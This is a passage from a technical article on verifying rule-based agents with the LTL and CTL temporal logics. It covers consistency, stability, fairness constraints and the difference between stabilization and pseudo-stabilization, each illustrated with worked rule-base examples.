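- LTL: G (¬(*b*=1 ∧ X *b*=0) ∧ ¬(*b*=0 ∧ X *b*=1))

Qu and Veres use these formulas for known variables and note that the same method works for unknown ones. Their definition compares a known variable with its initial value, while the formulas compare neighbouring states. The result is the same because the first departure from the initial value is a change between neighbouring states. An unknown variable may become true or false once, since neither half of the formula applies while it is unknown.

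The formulas are easy to adapt. If a model covers several reasoning cycles, let *input* be true in every state where new readings have just arrived. Then G (*b*=1 → X (*input* ∨ *b*=1)) and its mirror image for *b*=0 forbid reversals within a cycle but allow them between cycles. To allow each variable at most one reversal, a designer can use G (*b*=1 → X (*b*=0 → G *b*=0)) and its mirror image. In the example with *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the variables *a* and *d* pass this test, while *b* and *c* fail it.

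If a rule base satisfies the reversal formulas for all its variables, it cannot contain a clash either. Suppose two rules clash over *b*. If *b* already has a value, one successor reverses it. If *b* is unknown, it gets a value in this step. If both guards are still true in the next step, the clash recurs and one successor reverses *b*. Otherwise, at least one guard has stopped being true. Under the truth tables that rank "unknown" between false and true, this can only happen if a variable in that guard changes from true to false or from false to true, which is also a reversal.

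LTL can therefore express strict consistency using only the variables' values. (All three rule bases in the proof above reverse *p*, so none is strictly consistent.) The relaxed definition, which permits reversals, needs the separate check for clashes.

### The three-variable example

The rule base *a* → ¬*b* ∧ *c*, ¬*b* → ¬*c* has one pair of opposing rules, *a* → *c* and ¬*b* → ¬*c*. Its overlap *C* is *a* ∧ ¬*b*. Under synchronous semantics, the four reachable valuations give these results:

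| Valuation (*a*, *b*, *c*) | Next | *C* | EX *c*=1 | EX *c*=0 | *c* can reverse in the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0?? | 0?? | no | no | no | no |
| 1?? | 101 | no | yes | no | no |
| 101 | 101 or 100 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 100 | 101 or 100 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

All the formulas hold from 0?? and fail from 1??. A system must satisfy a formula from every initial state, so the rule base fails each check. The shortest counterexample to G ¬*C* is the run 1??, 101. A counterexample to the reversal formula for *c* needs a third valuation, 100. The rule base does satisfy the useless LTL formula G ¬(X *c*=1 ∧ X *c*=0).

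*C* is true at 101, so an engineer who logs the enabled rules along with the values can detect the clash even on the path that stays at 101 forever.

### When the agent applies one rule at a time

Under interleaving semantics, the fork formula can indicate a clash where none exists. Suppose a robot has the rules *arrived* → ¬*moving* and *arrived* → *lamp*, where *arrived* and *moving* are true and *lamp* is unknown. Applying the first rule makes *moving* false, and applying the second leaves it true. EX *moving*=1 ∧ EX *moving*=0 is therefore true, which indicates a clash over *moving*, although no rule ever makes *moving* true. The overlap formula correctly indicates no clash because there is no pair of opposing rules.

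The shorthand AG ¬(EX *b* ∧ EX ¬*b*) raises even more false alarms if ¬*b* means "*b* is not true", since this includes the value "unknown". With the harmless rules *a* → *b* and *a* → *c*, applying either rule first leaves the other rule's variable unknown, so the formula flags a clash over both *b* and *c*. The fork formula still catches every real clash, because when two opposing rules are enabled, applying one produces a successor with *b*=1 and applying the other produces one with *b*=0.

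Under interleaving semantics, an agent applies one rule at a time and never gives a variable two values at once, so Qu and Veres do not check for clashes. But opposing rules can still be enabled together, and then the outcome may depend on which of them the agent applies last. Ramirez and de Antonio count this as an inconsistency. Their example has three rules: "if *r* and *s*, delete *p*", "if *t*, add *p*" and "if *p* is absent, add *q*". If *r*, *s* and *t* are true, an agent that applies the rules in the order first, third, second ends up with both *p* and *q*, but one that applies them in the order second, first, third ends up with *q* but not *p*.

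The overlap formula detects opposing rules under either semantics, but the results can differ. The rule base with *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* has no clashes when the agent applies all enabled rules at once. For an agent that applies one rule at a time, Qu and Veres describe a path that begins 1???, 11??, 11?1, 1101. In the last valuation, *a* → *b* and ¬*c* ∧ *d* → ¬*b* are both enabled. A designer therefore has to run the check with the update scheme the agent uses.

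### Consistency and satisfiability

An older test ignores the order of reasoning. It treats the rules as ordinary logical implications and checks whether they are satisfiable together with the known facts, meaning that some choice of values for the unknown variables makes all the rules and facts true. Qu and Veres first pose the robot's problem in this form. They note that the test can be inefficient because the number of valuations may grow exponentially with the number of variables.

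If the facts and rules are satisfiable, the agent's reasoning cannot contain a clash or a reversal. Satisfiability means that some assignment of values makes all the facts and rules true, and the agent's initial values agree with this assignment. As long as the agent's values agree with it, any guard the agent finds true is also true under the assignment, and so is the rule's conclusion. Each new value therefore agrees with the assignment too, so two rules can never give the same belief opposite values.

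The converse is false. For example, a robot may have the rules *order* → *go*, *person* → ¬*go* and ¬*person* → ¬*go*, with *order* true and *person* unknown. The agent makes *go* true and applies no other rule, since neither of the other guards is true, and every consistency formula passes. But the last two rules forbid *go* whether or not someone is in the doorway, so the facts and rules are not satisfiable. Model checking reveals this fault only if the designer declares *person* as a known variable, in which case the rules clash for both of its values.

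The relaxed definition differs more from satisfiability. In the example with *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, if *a* is true, it implies *b* and *d*, and these imply ¬*a*, so the rules cannot all be satisfied while *a* is true. The agent still reaches 0100, which satisfies every rule, by giving up the fact it started from. Qu and Veres list this as a second question for the robot, asking whether it can change some of its facts to agree with its rules when the two conflict.

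A satisfiability test can also miss conflicts that depend on uncertain percepts. If the only rules are *order* → *go* and *person* → ¬*go*, and *order* is true, the test succeeds by setting *person* to false, even though someone may be in the doorway. A safe test has to try both values of *person* and choose values only for variables that the agent itself determines, such as *go*. It then finds that the rules conflict when someone is in the doorway.

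## Stability: reasoning that settles

A valuation is settled if no enabled rule changes it. In the rule base with *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the valuation 0100 is settled because it enables no rule. The valuation 0110 enables the rule *b* ∧ *c* → ¬*d*, but it is also settled because *d* is already false. For Boolean networks and their relatives with more than two values, *Beyond Boolean networks* (2024) calls such a state a "fixed point" or "stable state" and defines it by the equation *F*(*x*) = *x*, where *F* computes the next state from the current one.

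A rule base is stable if its reasoning ends in a settled valuation from every starting valuation. A rule base can have a settled valuation without being stable. *Beyond Boolean networks* calculates that, among all functions from a set of *q* states to itself, the proportion with at least one fixed point is 1 − ((*q* − 1)/*q*)^*q*, which stays above 63 per cent however large *q* is. Many of these systems still loop from other starting states.

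The simplest unstable case is the agent that keeps changing its mind between the lift and the stairs. Let *lift* be true if the plan is to take the lift and false if it is to take the stairs. The rules are *lift* → ¬*lift* and ¬*lift* → *lift*. If the designer declares *lift* known, its value alternates forever from either starting point. If the designer declares it unknown, neither guard is true, and the reasoning settles at once with the plan undecided. Qu and Veres define stability "from any valuation", which would make this rule base unstable under both declarations. Their formulas are weaker than this definition because a model checker tests a formula only from the initial states.

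### The formulas

A variable that has come to rest is true for ever, false for ever or unknown for ever, which in LTL is:

G *b*=1 ∨ G *b*=0 ∨ G *b*=?

The three G operators have to stay separate because G (*b*=1 ∨ *b*=0 ∨ *b*=?) only means that *b* always has some value, which is true on every path. The third option, *b*=?, is necessary because the rules may never determine an unknown variable. When *a* starts out false in the example, the valuation stays at 0??? and three variables remain unknown. Known variables need only the first two options.

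Qu and Veres join these conditions for all variables and put "eventually" in front:

F ((G *b*₁=1 ∨ G *b*₁=0 ∨ G *b*₁=?) ∧ … ∧ (G *b*ₙ=1 ∨ G *b*ₙ=0 ∨ G *b*ₙ=?))

Their CTL version adds a path quantifier to each operator:

AF ((AG *b*₁=1 ∨ AG *b*₁=0 ∨ AG *b*₁=?) ∧ … ∧ (AG *b*ₙ=1 ∨ AG *b*ₙ=0 ∨ AG *b*ₙ=?))

In the CTL version, the part after AF is true in exactly the settled valuations, because it requires that no continuation changes any variable. AF then requires every path to reach such a valuation. In a synchronous model without clashes, only one path starts from each initial valuation, so the two formulas agree. They can disagree where a valuation has several successors.

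An engineer can also check one variable at a time. If every variable eventually stops changing, then all of them are constant once the last one has stopped. The long LTL formula is therefore equivalent to requiring F (G *b*=1 ∨ G *b*=0 ∨ G *b*=?) for every variable *b*. Separate checks also show which beliefs fail to settle.

### Persistence

Properties of the form "eventually always" are called persistence properties. The name comes from Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, who classify properties by how often a desirable condition *p* has to hold:

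| Class | Formula | When *p* holds |
|---|---|---|
| safety | G *p* | always |
| guarantee | F *p* | at least once |
| recurrence | GF *p* | infinitely often |
| persistence | FG *p* | always, from some point on |

Manna and Pnueli write that persistence formulas usually describe "eventual stabilization", and that they allow any delay before it occurs. They prove that combining persistence properties with "and" or "or" gives another persistence property. The stability formula combines FG *b*=1, FG *b*=0 and FG *b*=? for each variable in this way, so it is also a persistence formula. Spot, a software library for temporal logic, can determine a formula's class automatically.

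Stability can also be written more briefly as FG *R*, where *R* means "the last step did not reverse any variable". An unknown variable can receive its first value only once, so after finitely many steps the only possible changes are reversals. A run therefore settles if and only if reversals eventually stop. The reversal formulas for strict consistency amount to G *R*, which forbids reversals from the beginning.

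The negation of a persistence property is a recurrence property, so reversals occur infinitely often on a run that never settles. Katoen (2019) explains in *Model Checking Lecture #6* that, in a finite transition system, FG *p* fails exactly when some reachable cycle passes through a state where *p* is false. A counterexample to stability is therefore a run that goes from an initial valuation to a loop in which at least one variable takes both values, and then repeats that loop forever.

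### A run with six reversals

The rule base with *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* has six rules if one groups those with the same guard. Under synchronous semantics, the run from 1??? goes as follows:

| Valuation (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) | Enabled rules | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1??? | *a* → *b* ∧ *d* | *b* and *d* become true |
| 11?1 | *a* → *b* ∧ *d*; *b* ∧ *d* → ¬*c* ∧ ¬*a* | *c* becomes false; *a* switches to false |
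| 0101 | *b* ∧ *d* → ¬*c* ∧ ¬*a*; ¬*c* ∧ *d* → ¬*b* | *b* switches to false |
| 0001 | ¬*c* ∧ *d* → ¬*b*; ¬*b* ∧ *d* → *c* | *c* switches to true |
| 0011 | ¬*b* ∧ *d* → *c*; *c* ∧ *d* → *b* | *b* switches to true |
| 0111 | *b* ∧ *d* → ¬*c* ∧ ¬*a*; *c* ∧ *d* → *b*; *b* ∧ *c* → ¬*d* | *c* and *d* switch to false |
| 0100 | none | nothing |

The variable *a* is constant from 0101 onwards and *b* from 0111 onwards, while *c* and *d* reach their final values only at 0100. Since the run from 0??? is stable from the start, both initial valuations satisfy the stability formulas.

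Four of the six guards require *d* to be true, so the reasoning stops once *b* ∧ *c* → ¬*d* makes *d* false. Without that rule, the valuation after 0111 would be 0101, and the agent would repeat 0101, 0001, 0011, 0111 forever. An agent that applies one rule at a time can still get into the same loop if it never chooses that rule.

### Why an unstable rule base is inconsistent

Qu and Veres prove that every unstable rule base is inconsistent in the strict sense. A rule base with a reachable clash is inconsistent already, so the proof only has to deal with rule bases without one. In these, each valuation has a single successor, and a run that shows the same valuation twice in a row has settled. The rest of the argument has four steps:

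1. There are only finitely many valuations, so an infinite run must return to one it has already visited.
2. If the run never settles, the valuation changes between the two visits. At least one variable therefore changes and later returns to its earlier value.
3. That earlier value cannot be "unknown", because no rule can make a variable unknown. The variable must have gone from true to false and back, or from false to true and back.
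4. Either change is a reversal, which the strict definition forbids.

It also follows that the agent's rules and starting facts are not satisfiable together, since satisfiable ones never lead to a reversal. Qu and Veres add that the agent can itself detect the problem by storing the valuations it has passed through and comparing each new one with them. If the new valuation matches the one immediately before it, the reasoning has settled, and if it matches an older one, the reasoning is in a loop.

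In terms of the formulas, the theorem is that G *R* implies FG *R*. In a strictly consistent rule base, the only permitted change is for an unknown variable to receive its first value, and every step before the reasoning settles must make at least one such change. Reasoning that starts with *k* unknown variables therefore settles within *k* steps. The run from 1??? starts with three unknown variables and takes six steps, which would be impossible without reversals.

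The converse of the theorem is false. The single rule *a* → ¬*a* reverses *a* once and then stops, so it is stable but inconsistent.

A designer who forbids all reversals therefore does not need a separate stability check, because any rule base that passes the consistency check is stable. The stability check matters under the relaxed definition, which allows reversals. The strict check rejects both the six-rule example, in which even the starting fact *a* is reversed, and the version without *b* ∧ *c* → ¬*d*. The check for clashes accepts both, so only the stability check distinguishes the version that stops from the one that loops. The lift rules also never clash, because their guards are never true together, but they run forever.

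### Settling on a harmful conclusion

Suppose a household robot has the rules *smoke* → *leave* (if there is smoke, leave the house) and *leave* → *lock* (when leaving, lock the door). The known variables are *smoke* and *person* (someone is inside), and the unknown ones are *leave* and *lock*. When *smoke* and *person* are both true, the robot decides to leave and then to lock the door. Its reasoning then settles without any clash or reversal, even though the robot locks someone in a burning house.

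Computer scientists draw the same distinction for ordinary programs. Manna and Pnueli call a program partially correct if every run that terminates ends with the right result, which leaves open whether any run terminates. Total correctness requires both termination and the right result. Stability corresponds to termination, so the designer has to state separately which conclusions are acceptable. Let *ok* be true in every valuation except those in which *smoke*, *person* and *lock* are all true. The formula

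AF AG *ok*

requires every run to reach a point after which *ok* always holds. It fails for the household robot when there is smoke and someone is inside, and holds from the other three initial valuations.

Replacing *leave* → *lock* with *leave* ∧ ¬*person* → *lock* fixes the problem. Adding the rule *smoke* ∧ *person* → ¬*lock* instead would clash with *leave* → *lock* as soon as the robot decides to leave. With the replacement, *lock* stays unknown if someone is inside, which satisfies *ok* as defined here. A designer who wants a definite decision not to lock the door needs a condition that requires *lock* to be false. Stability alone does not require any decision, and even an agent with no rules is stable.

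AF AG *ok* does not replace the stability formula either, because the reasoning could satisfy it while other variables keep changing. *Model Checking of Hybrid Systems*, by Podelski and Wagner, gives the example of a heating system that has to bring a plant's temperature to between 20 and 25 degrees and keep it there. The system meets this requirement even though the heater keeps switching on and off. An agent that must reach an acceptable conclusion and stop has to satisfy both formulas. In CTL, one can combine them by adding "∧ *ok*" inside the outer brackets of the stability formula.

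The combined requirement still allows *ok* to be false for a while. This is harmless if the robot acts only after its reasoning has settled. If it may act on a provisional conclusion, it needs the stronger requirement AG *ok*.

### Other meanings of stability

Some biologists define stability more strictly. Cook, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Finding instability in biological models*, treat every state of a network as a possible start and call the network stable only if it always ends in the same state. A network with two possible end states, such as one that represents a developmental switch, counts as unstable. This definition suits a cell that should return to equilibrium after a disturbance, but an agent should usually reach different conclusions from different facts. The six-rule example settles at 0??? if *a* is false and at 0100 if *a* is true, so it would count as unstable under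 their definition.

A more useful requirement is that an agent always reaches the same conclusion from the same facts. Stability does not guarantee this if rules clash. With the rules *p* → *b*, *p* → ¬*b* and *p* → ¬*p*, every run settles after one step, but *b* may end up true or false. A designer can detect this with the CTL formula EF AG *b*=1 ∧ EF AG *b*=0, which is true in an initial valuation if *b* can settle on either value from there.

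Stable reasoning can also be very slow. Rules can make *n* known variables behave like the digits of a binary counter, which adds one in each step and stops when every digit is 1. This rule base is stable and has no clashes, but it takes 2^*n* − 1 steps to settle from all zeros. With 30 variables, that is 1,073,741,823 steps, or about 18 minutes at a million steps per second. A designer can nest AX operators to require the reasoning to settle within a fixed number of steps. If *S* means that a valuation is settled, *S* ∨ AX (*S* ∨ AX *S*) means the reasoning settles within two steps.

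*Event Systems and Access Control* uses the word in yet another sense, where "stable *P*" means that once *P* is true, it stays true. This is a safety property and does not guarantee that *P* ever becomes true.

In control theory, stability usually concerns a physical quantity and a single equilibrium point. García Soto and Prabhakar describe a system as globally asymptotically stable if it converges to the equilibrium from any starting state. Such a system may approach the equilibrium without ever reaching it, whereas a stable rule base reaches its settled valuation after finitely many steps. Podelski and Wagner's heating system has no equilibrium point, so they instead require every run to end up in a given region and stay there, which is the LTL property FG. In *Deriving Liveness Properties of Hybrid Systems from Reachable Sets and Lyapunov-like Certificates*, Battista and Tonetta automate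 proofs of such properties for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switching. Their method searches for functions that decrease along every run, derives LTL constraints from them and passes these to a model checker.

Control engineers often also want small disturbances to have only small effects. A stable rule base does not guarantee this, because changing one percept from false to true can reverse the agent's final decision.

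## Where the CTL and LTL formulas for stability disagree

An agent that applies one enabled rule at a time often has a choice of rules, so a valuation can have several successors. The two stability formulas can then give different results for the same rule base. The CTL formula follows the pattern AF AG and the LTL formula the pattern FG, and two rules are enough to separate them:

- *q* → *q*
- *q* → *p*

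Here the agent starts in state 1?, meaning that *q* is true and *p* is unknown. Applying *q* → *q* leaves it there, and applying *q* → *p* takes it to 11, where neither rule has any further effect. The agent never concludes *p* on the path where it applies *q* → *q* forever, but it concludes *p* after finitely many steps on every other path.

The LTL formula is true because every path eventually becomes constant. On the first path *p* is unknown forever, and on all the others *p* is true from some point on. The CTL formula is false because it requires every path to reach a valuation from which no continuation changes any variable. The first path stays at 1? forever, and 1? is not such a valuation, since the agent could still apply *q* → *p* in the next step.

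AF AG is therefore the stronger pattern. If AF AG *p* holds, every path reaches a state from which *p* stays true on all continuations, including the path's own, so FG *p* holds too. The reverse fails whenever a system can stay where it is forever while a change remains possible. The delivery robot that may wait at its depot forever is another example, because FG *still* is true of it and AF AG *still* is false.

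The CTL formula gives the right answer for the two rules, because stability requires the reasoning to end in a settled valuation and 1? is not settled. LTL can express the same requirement if the labels record more than the values of the variables. Let *S* be true in a valuation if every enabled rule has already had its effect. For the two rules, *S* is true when *q* is not true or *p* is true. *S* labels exactly the settled valuations, so the LTL formula F *S* has the same truth value as the CTL stability formula for every rule base. F *S* is false on the path that stays at 1?.

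The two formulas agree when each valuation has only one successor. Only one path then leads on from each state, so AG *p* is true in a state exactly when G *p* is true on that path. A synchronous agent whose rules never clash meets this condition, so a designer who has already ruled out clashes can use either formula for such an agent. If rules clash, the formulas can disagree. For example, with the rules *b* → *b* and *b* → ¬*b*, and *b* known and true, a synchronous agent can go from 1 to either 1 or 0, and then stays at 0 if it gets there. Every path becomes constant, so the LTL formula holds, but the CTL formula fails because the path that stays at 1 could always still drop to 0.

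### A definition of LTL that hides the difference

Qu and Veres present the two stability formulas as alternatives. Under their nonstandard definition of LTL, in which every temporal operator quantifies over all paths, the two are equivalent, because ◇□*p* then means AF AG *p*. (The definition also admits finite paths. Taken literally, a path could then consist of the present state alone, and ◇*p* would mean that *p* is already true, so Qu and Veres must intend infinite paths.)

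*Verify LTL with Fairness Assumptions Efficiently* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2016) uses the standard definition of LTL, in which the whole formula is evaluated along one path, and implements its method in NuSMV. For interleaving semantics, Qu and Veres recommend checking the LTL stability formula with NuSMV or SPIN, another LTL model checker. Either tool would report that the two-rule agent is stable, although it is unstable under Qu and Veres's definition of LTL.

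The same definition makes the LTL check for clashes, ¬◇*C*, too weak, since one path without a clash is enough to satisfy it. Suppose the designer adds the rules *p* → *r* and *p* → ¬*r*, which conflict as soon as *p* is true. Under interleaving semantics, one path stays in the state where *q* is true and *p* is unknown, so the paper's version of ¬◇*C* holds, even though applying a single rule leads to a state where *C* is true. A synchronous agent has to apply *q* → *p* in its first step, so its only path reaches *C* and the formula is correctly false.

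### Why no CTL formula means FG *p*

Emerson and Halpern had already proved that CTL has no equivalent of A(FG *p*). In June 2026, Benerecetti and colleagues gave a general test for such cases by proving that an LTL property has an equivalent in CTL with past operators, such as "yesterday" and "since", exactly when a deterministic Büchi automaton recognises it. They abbreviate this logic to PCTL, which in other papers usually stands for probabilistic CTL, a logic that puts bounds on probabilities.

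A Büchi automaton reads an infinite sequence of labels and has finitely many internal states, some marked as final. It accepts the sequence if it passes through final states infinitely often. It is deterministic if its current state and the next label together determine its next state. A deterministic automaton with two states can recognise GF *p*. It moves to the final state whenever it reads a label with *p*, and to the other state otherwise. GF *p* therefore passes the test, and it also has an equivalent in ordinary CTL, AG AF *p*.

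FG *p* fails. Suppose a deterministic Büchi automaton accepted exactly the sequences on which *p* is true from some point on.

1. The automaton accepts the sequence *p*, *p*, *p*, …, so it reaches a final state after some number of labels. At that point, insert one label without *p*.
2. If only labels with *p* followed, the sequence would still satisfy FG *p*, so the automaton must reach a final state again. At that point, insert another label without *p*.
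3. Repeating this forever produces a sequence on which the automaton passes through final states infinitely often. It accepts the sequence, although *p* is false infinitely often.

The argument depends on determinism, because the automaton must behave the same way on a shared beginning whatever comes later. Therefore no CTL formula, even with past operators, is equivalent to FG *p*. Passing the test is necessary for expressibility in ordinary CTL, but nobody yet has a general method for deciding when a formula can do without its past operators.

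This result concerns transition systems in general. For a single rule base, CTL can express the LTL version of stability, because the labels of each state give its whole valuation and no two states look alike. With finitely many valuations, a run can keep changing forever only if it leaves some valuation and later returns to it. Let *v* be true in one particular valuation and nowhere else. The CTL formula

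AG (*v* → AX (*v* ∨ AG ¬*v*))

means that the agent never returns to this valuation after leaving it. Joining such formulas for all valuations with "and" gives the same result as the LTL stability formula. The price is length. A rule base with one known and three unknown variables needs 54 of these formulas, and one with ten of each needs more than 60 million.

### "Cannot deviate" and "does not deviate"

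Researchers who study distributed systems draw the same distinction. Burns, Gouda and Miller (1993), in *Stabilization and pseudo-stabilization*, consider systems that should recover from any starting state, for example after a fault has scrambled their memory. They define a specification *F* as a set of runs:

- a system stabilizes to *F* if each of its runs reaches a state from which every possible run is in *F*;
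- it pseudo-stabilizes to *F* if the remainder of each of its runs is in *F* from some state on.

Every run of a stabilizing system reaches a point after which the system cannot deviate from its specification, which is the CTL pattern AF AG. Pseudo-stabilization, the LTL pattern FG, requires only that every run eventually stops deviating, even if the system could still deviate. Their example of a system that pseudo-stabilizes without stabilizing has two states, *p* and *q*, with steps from *p* to *p*, from *p* to *q* and from *q* to *q*, and its specification is that the state never changes. The two-rule agent has the same diagram, with 1? in place of *p* and 11 in place of *q*.

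Burns and colleagues regard pseudo-stabilization as adequate for most practical purposes. An outside observer sees only one run, and can notice that the system no longer deviates but never that it has become unable to deviate. Their main example is the alternating-bit protocol, which sends messages over a channel that loses some of them, and which pseudo-stabilizes without stabilizing. They advise against changing such systems if making them stabilize would have serious drawbacks.

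They also prove that a stabilizing system with *n* states follows its specification from the (*n* + 1)th state of a run at the latest, whereas the weaker property, pseudo-stabilization, guarantees no such limit. For this reason, Dolev and colleagues (2011), in *Information Processing Letters*, consider the alternating-bit protocol unsuitable for most tasks. According to *Bounding the Impact of Unbounded Attacks in Stabilization* (2010), an unlucky schedule can keep a pseudo-stabilizing protocol from reaching a state that guarantees good behaviour for an arbitrarily long time, though it cannot postpone the good behaviour itself in the same way.

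Current work still defines self-stabilization in the stronger sense. *Introducing the Self-Stabilizing SLEEPING Model* (2026) requires every execution to reach a "legitimate" configuration, and every execution from there to meet the specification. An algorithm is "silent" if its legitimate configurations are those in which it has nothing left to do. A silent algorithm is the closest counterpart to an agent whose reasoning ends in a settled valuation.

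For a rule-based agent, the lack of a time limit is a serious drawback. The two-rule agent may leave *p* unknown for a million steps and then conclude it, and any action it takes in the meantime ignores a conclusion it could have drawn at the start. The argument about outside observers is also weaker here, because a program with access to the rules can evaluate every guard to check whether the current valuation is settled.

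### The six-rule example, one rule at a time

The rule base with *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* settles at 0100 under synchronous semantics. Qu and Veres show that it can run forever if the agent applies one rule at a time. They give a path that goes from 1??? through 11??, 11?1 and 1101 to 0101, and then repeats four valuations:

| Valuation (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) | Enabled rules that would change it | Enabled rules without effect |
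|---|---|---|
| 0101 | ¬*c* ∧ *d* → ¬*b* | *b* ∧ *d* → ¬*c*; *b* ∧ *d* → ¬*a* |
| 0001 | ¬*b* ∧ *d* → *c* | ¬*c* ∧ *d* → ¬*b* |
| 0011 | *c* ∧ *d* → *b* | ¬*b* ∧ *d* → *c* |
| 0111 | *b* ∧ *d* → ¬*c*; *b* ∧ *c* → ¬*d* | *b* ∧ *d* → ¬*a*; *c* ∧ *d* → *b* |

The agent has a choice that matters only at 0111. If it applies *b* ∧ *d* → ¬*c*, it returns to 0101. If it applies *b* ∧ *c* → ¬*d*, the loop ends. On the looping path, the values of *b* and *c* never stop changing, so both stability formulas are false.

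Qu and Veres consider such a path unrealistic because the agent passes over the same enabled rule every time. A fairness assumption excludes paths of this kind from the check. *Just Verification of Mutual Exclusion Algorithms with (Non-)Blocking and (Non-)Atomic Registers* (2026) defines the two best-known versions, which for rules amount to the following:

- weak fairness: if a rule is enabled without interruption from some point on, the agent applies it infinitely often;
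- strong fairness: if a rule is enabled infinitely often, the agent applies it infinitely often.

Weak fairness does not exclude the loop. The rule *b* ∧ *c* → ¬*d* is enabled at 0111 but not at the other three valuations, so it never stays enabled, and neither does any other rule in the table. Strong fairness excludes the loop because the agent reaches 0111 infinitely often and would eventually have to apply *b* ∧ *c* → ¬*d*.

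In LTL, a designer can add the assumption to the property and check *fair* → *f*, where *f* is the stability formula and *fair* describes the fair paths. Qu and Veres write the constraint for a rule in terms of its guard and its effect. For *b* ∧ *c* → ¬*d*, it is

GF (*b*=1 ∧ *c*=1) → GF *d*=0

They state that the six-rule example needs only this one constraint. That is correct if the agent applies all the assignments in a grouped rule such as *a* → *b* ∧ *d* together. In their looping path, however, the agent makes *b* true in one step and *d* in the next, so it applies each assignment separately. The rule base then has eight rules, and two more loops satisfy the constraint.

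In one of these loops, the agent alternates between 1101 and 1001, using ¬*c* ∧ *d* → ¬*b* in one direction and *a* → *b* in the other. The guard *b* ∧ *c* is never true there, so the constraint holds trivially. In the other loop, the agent alternates between 1111 and 1110, using *b* ∧ *c* → ¬*d* and *a* → *d*, so *d* is false infinitely often and the constraint is met. In both loops, the rule *b* ∧ *d* → ¬*a* is repeatedly applicable, but the agent never uses it. With a second constraint for this rule, GF (*b*=1 ∧ *d*=1) → GF *a*=0, the LTL stability formula holds.

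Qu and Veres also propose a search for fairness constraints. It starts with no fairness assumption, uses the model checker to look for a loop, adds a constraint for every rule that the loop enables but never applies, and checks again. Their four-valuation loop never applies *b* ∧ *c* → ¬*d* or *b* ∧ *d* → ¬*a*, so the search would add both constraints in its first round.

### Different schedules, different beliefs

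Applying *b* ∧ *c* → ¬*d* at 0111 takes the agent to 0110. This valuation is settled because the only enabled rule is the one just applied. It is also the only settled valuation the agent can reach from 1??? by applying one rule at a time. The synchronous run ends at 0100 instead, so the two agents end with different values of *c* despite starting from the same facts and following the same rules.

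The difference arises at 0111. The synchronous agent applies *b* ∧ *d* → ¬*c* and *b* ∧ *c* → ¬*d* at the same time, so both *c* and *d* become false. The other agent makes *d* false first, so the rule that would make *c* false no longer applies and *c* stays true. A fairness assumption ensures that this agent's reasoning ends, but the agent still does not reach the synchronous result.

In other rule bases, the final beliefs depend on the order in which the agent applies its rules. Suppose a robot at a junction starts with plans to turn left and to turn right, and has the rules *left* → ¬*right* and *right* → ¬*left*. If it applies the first rule first, it keeps only the plan to turn left, so the second rule is no longer enabled. If it applies the second rule first, it keeps only the plan to turn right. A synchronous robot drops both plans. In each of the three cases, the reasoning settles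 after one step and satisfies both stability formulas.

Fairness cannot help here, because every run settles before the robot has passed over an enabled rule twice. The CTL test for two possible outcomes, EF AG *left*=1 ∧ EF AG *left*=0, detects the problem under interleaving semantics, but it is false for the synchronous robot because that robot has only one run. A designer has to compute the settled valuations under both update schemes and compare them to find out whether changing the scheme alters the conclusions.

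### A loop that fairness cannot break

Strong fairness does not make every such agent stable. Qu and Veres give a second example with the known variable *a* and the unknown variables *b*, *c*, *d* and *e*. It has seven rules if one groups those with the same guard. Sorted by the variable they set, the rules are:

| Variable | Guards of rules that make it true | Guards of rules that make it false |
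|---|---|---|
| *a* | none | *b* ∧ *d* |
| *b* | *a*; ¬*c* ∧ *d* | *c* ∧ *d* |
| *c* | *b* ∧ *d* | ¬*b* ∧ *d* |
| *d* | *a* | *b* ∧ *c* ∧ *e* |
| *e* | *a* | ¬*b* ∧ ¬*c* |

If *a* starts out true, the synchronous run is 1????, 11?11, 01111, 00101, and there it settles. An agent that applies one assignment at a time can also reach 01111. (The path that Qu and Veres print jumps there from 11?11 in one step, which changes two variables, so it leaves out a valuation such as 11111.) From 01111, the agent may continue with 00111, 00011 and 00010, and then it repeats

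00010, 01010, 01110, 00110, 00010, …

At each of these four valuations, exactly one enabled rule changes the valuation, and it leads to the next one in the loop. The only rule that could stop the reasoning is *b* ∧ *c* ∧ *e* → ¬*d*, and it stays disabled because *e* is false. Only *a* → *e* could make *e* true again, but *a* is false and no rule makes *a* true. The agent can therefore satisfy strong fairness without ever settling, as long as it occasionally applies the enabled rules that have no effect in the loop, such as *b* ∧ *d* → ¬*a*.

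The outcome depends on which of two rules the agent applies first. At 01111, it can apply *b* ∧ *c* ∧ *e* → ¬*d* and settle at 01101. If it goes on to 00011 instead, it can either apply ¬*b* ∧ ¬*c* → ¬*e*, which makes *e* false and traps it in the loop, or return to 01111 by making *b* and then *c* true. Strong fairness guarantees that it will eventually apply one of the two rules, but not which one.

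Choosing rules at random does not always prevent endless loops either. Qu and Veres argue that unfair loops rarely occur in practice because the agent chooses its rules at random. This holds for the six-rule loop, where the agent exits from 0111 half the time if all enabled rules are equally likely, so the probability of ten further rounds is 1 in 1,024. In the seven-rule example, however, the same random choice from 01111 leads to a settled valuation with probability 2/3 and to the endless loop with probability 1/3.

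### Fairness to every rule makes the formulas agree

The disagreement about the two-rule agent disappears if the agent treats *q* → *p* fairly. Even weak fairness excludes the path that stays at 1?, because the rule is always enabled there and the agent never applies it. Every remaining path reaches 11, and both formulas are true.

The same holds for any rule base. Suppose a run is fair to every rule and stays at one valuation from some point on. If this valuation were not settled, some enabled rule would change it. The rule's guard would stay true while the valuation stayed the same, so the agent would eventually have to apply the rule and change the valuation, which is a contradiction. So once a valuation stops changing on a fair run, it can no longer change. The CTL and LTL formulas then give the same result, provided that the A in AF also ranges over fair runs only. The AG inside it can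 keep its usual meaning, because the agent can start treating its rules fairly after any finite number of steps, so every possible change occurs on some fair run.

Weak fairness to all rules makes the formulas agree, but the result may still be "unstable", as it is for the six-rule example. Strong fairness to all eight of that example's single-assignment rules makes both formulas true. With only the two fairness constraints that make the LTL formula true, the CTL formula is still false, because the agent might apply *a* → *b* forever at 11??, where *a* → *d* would change the valuation.

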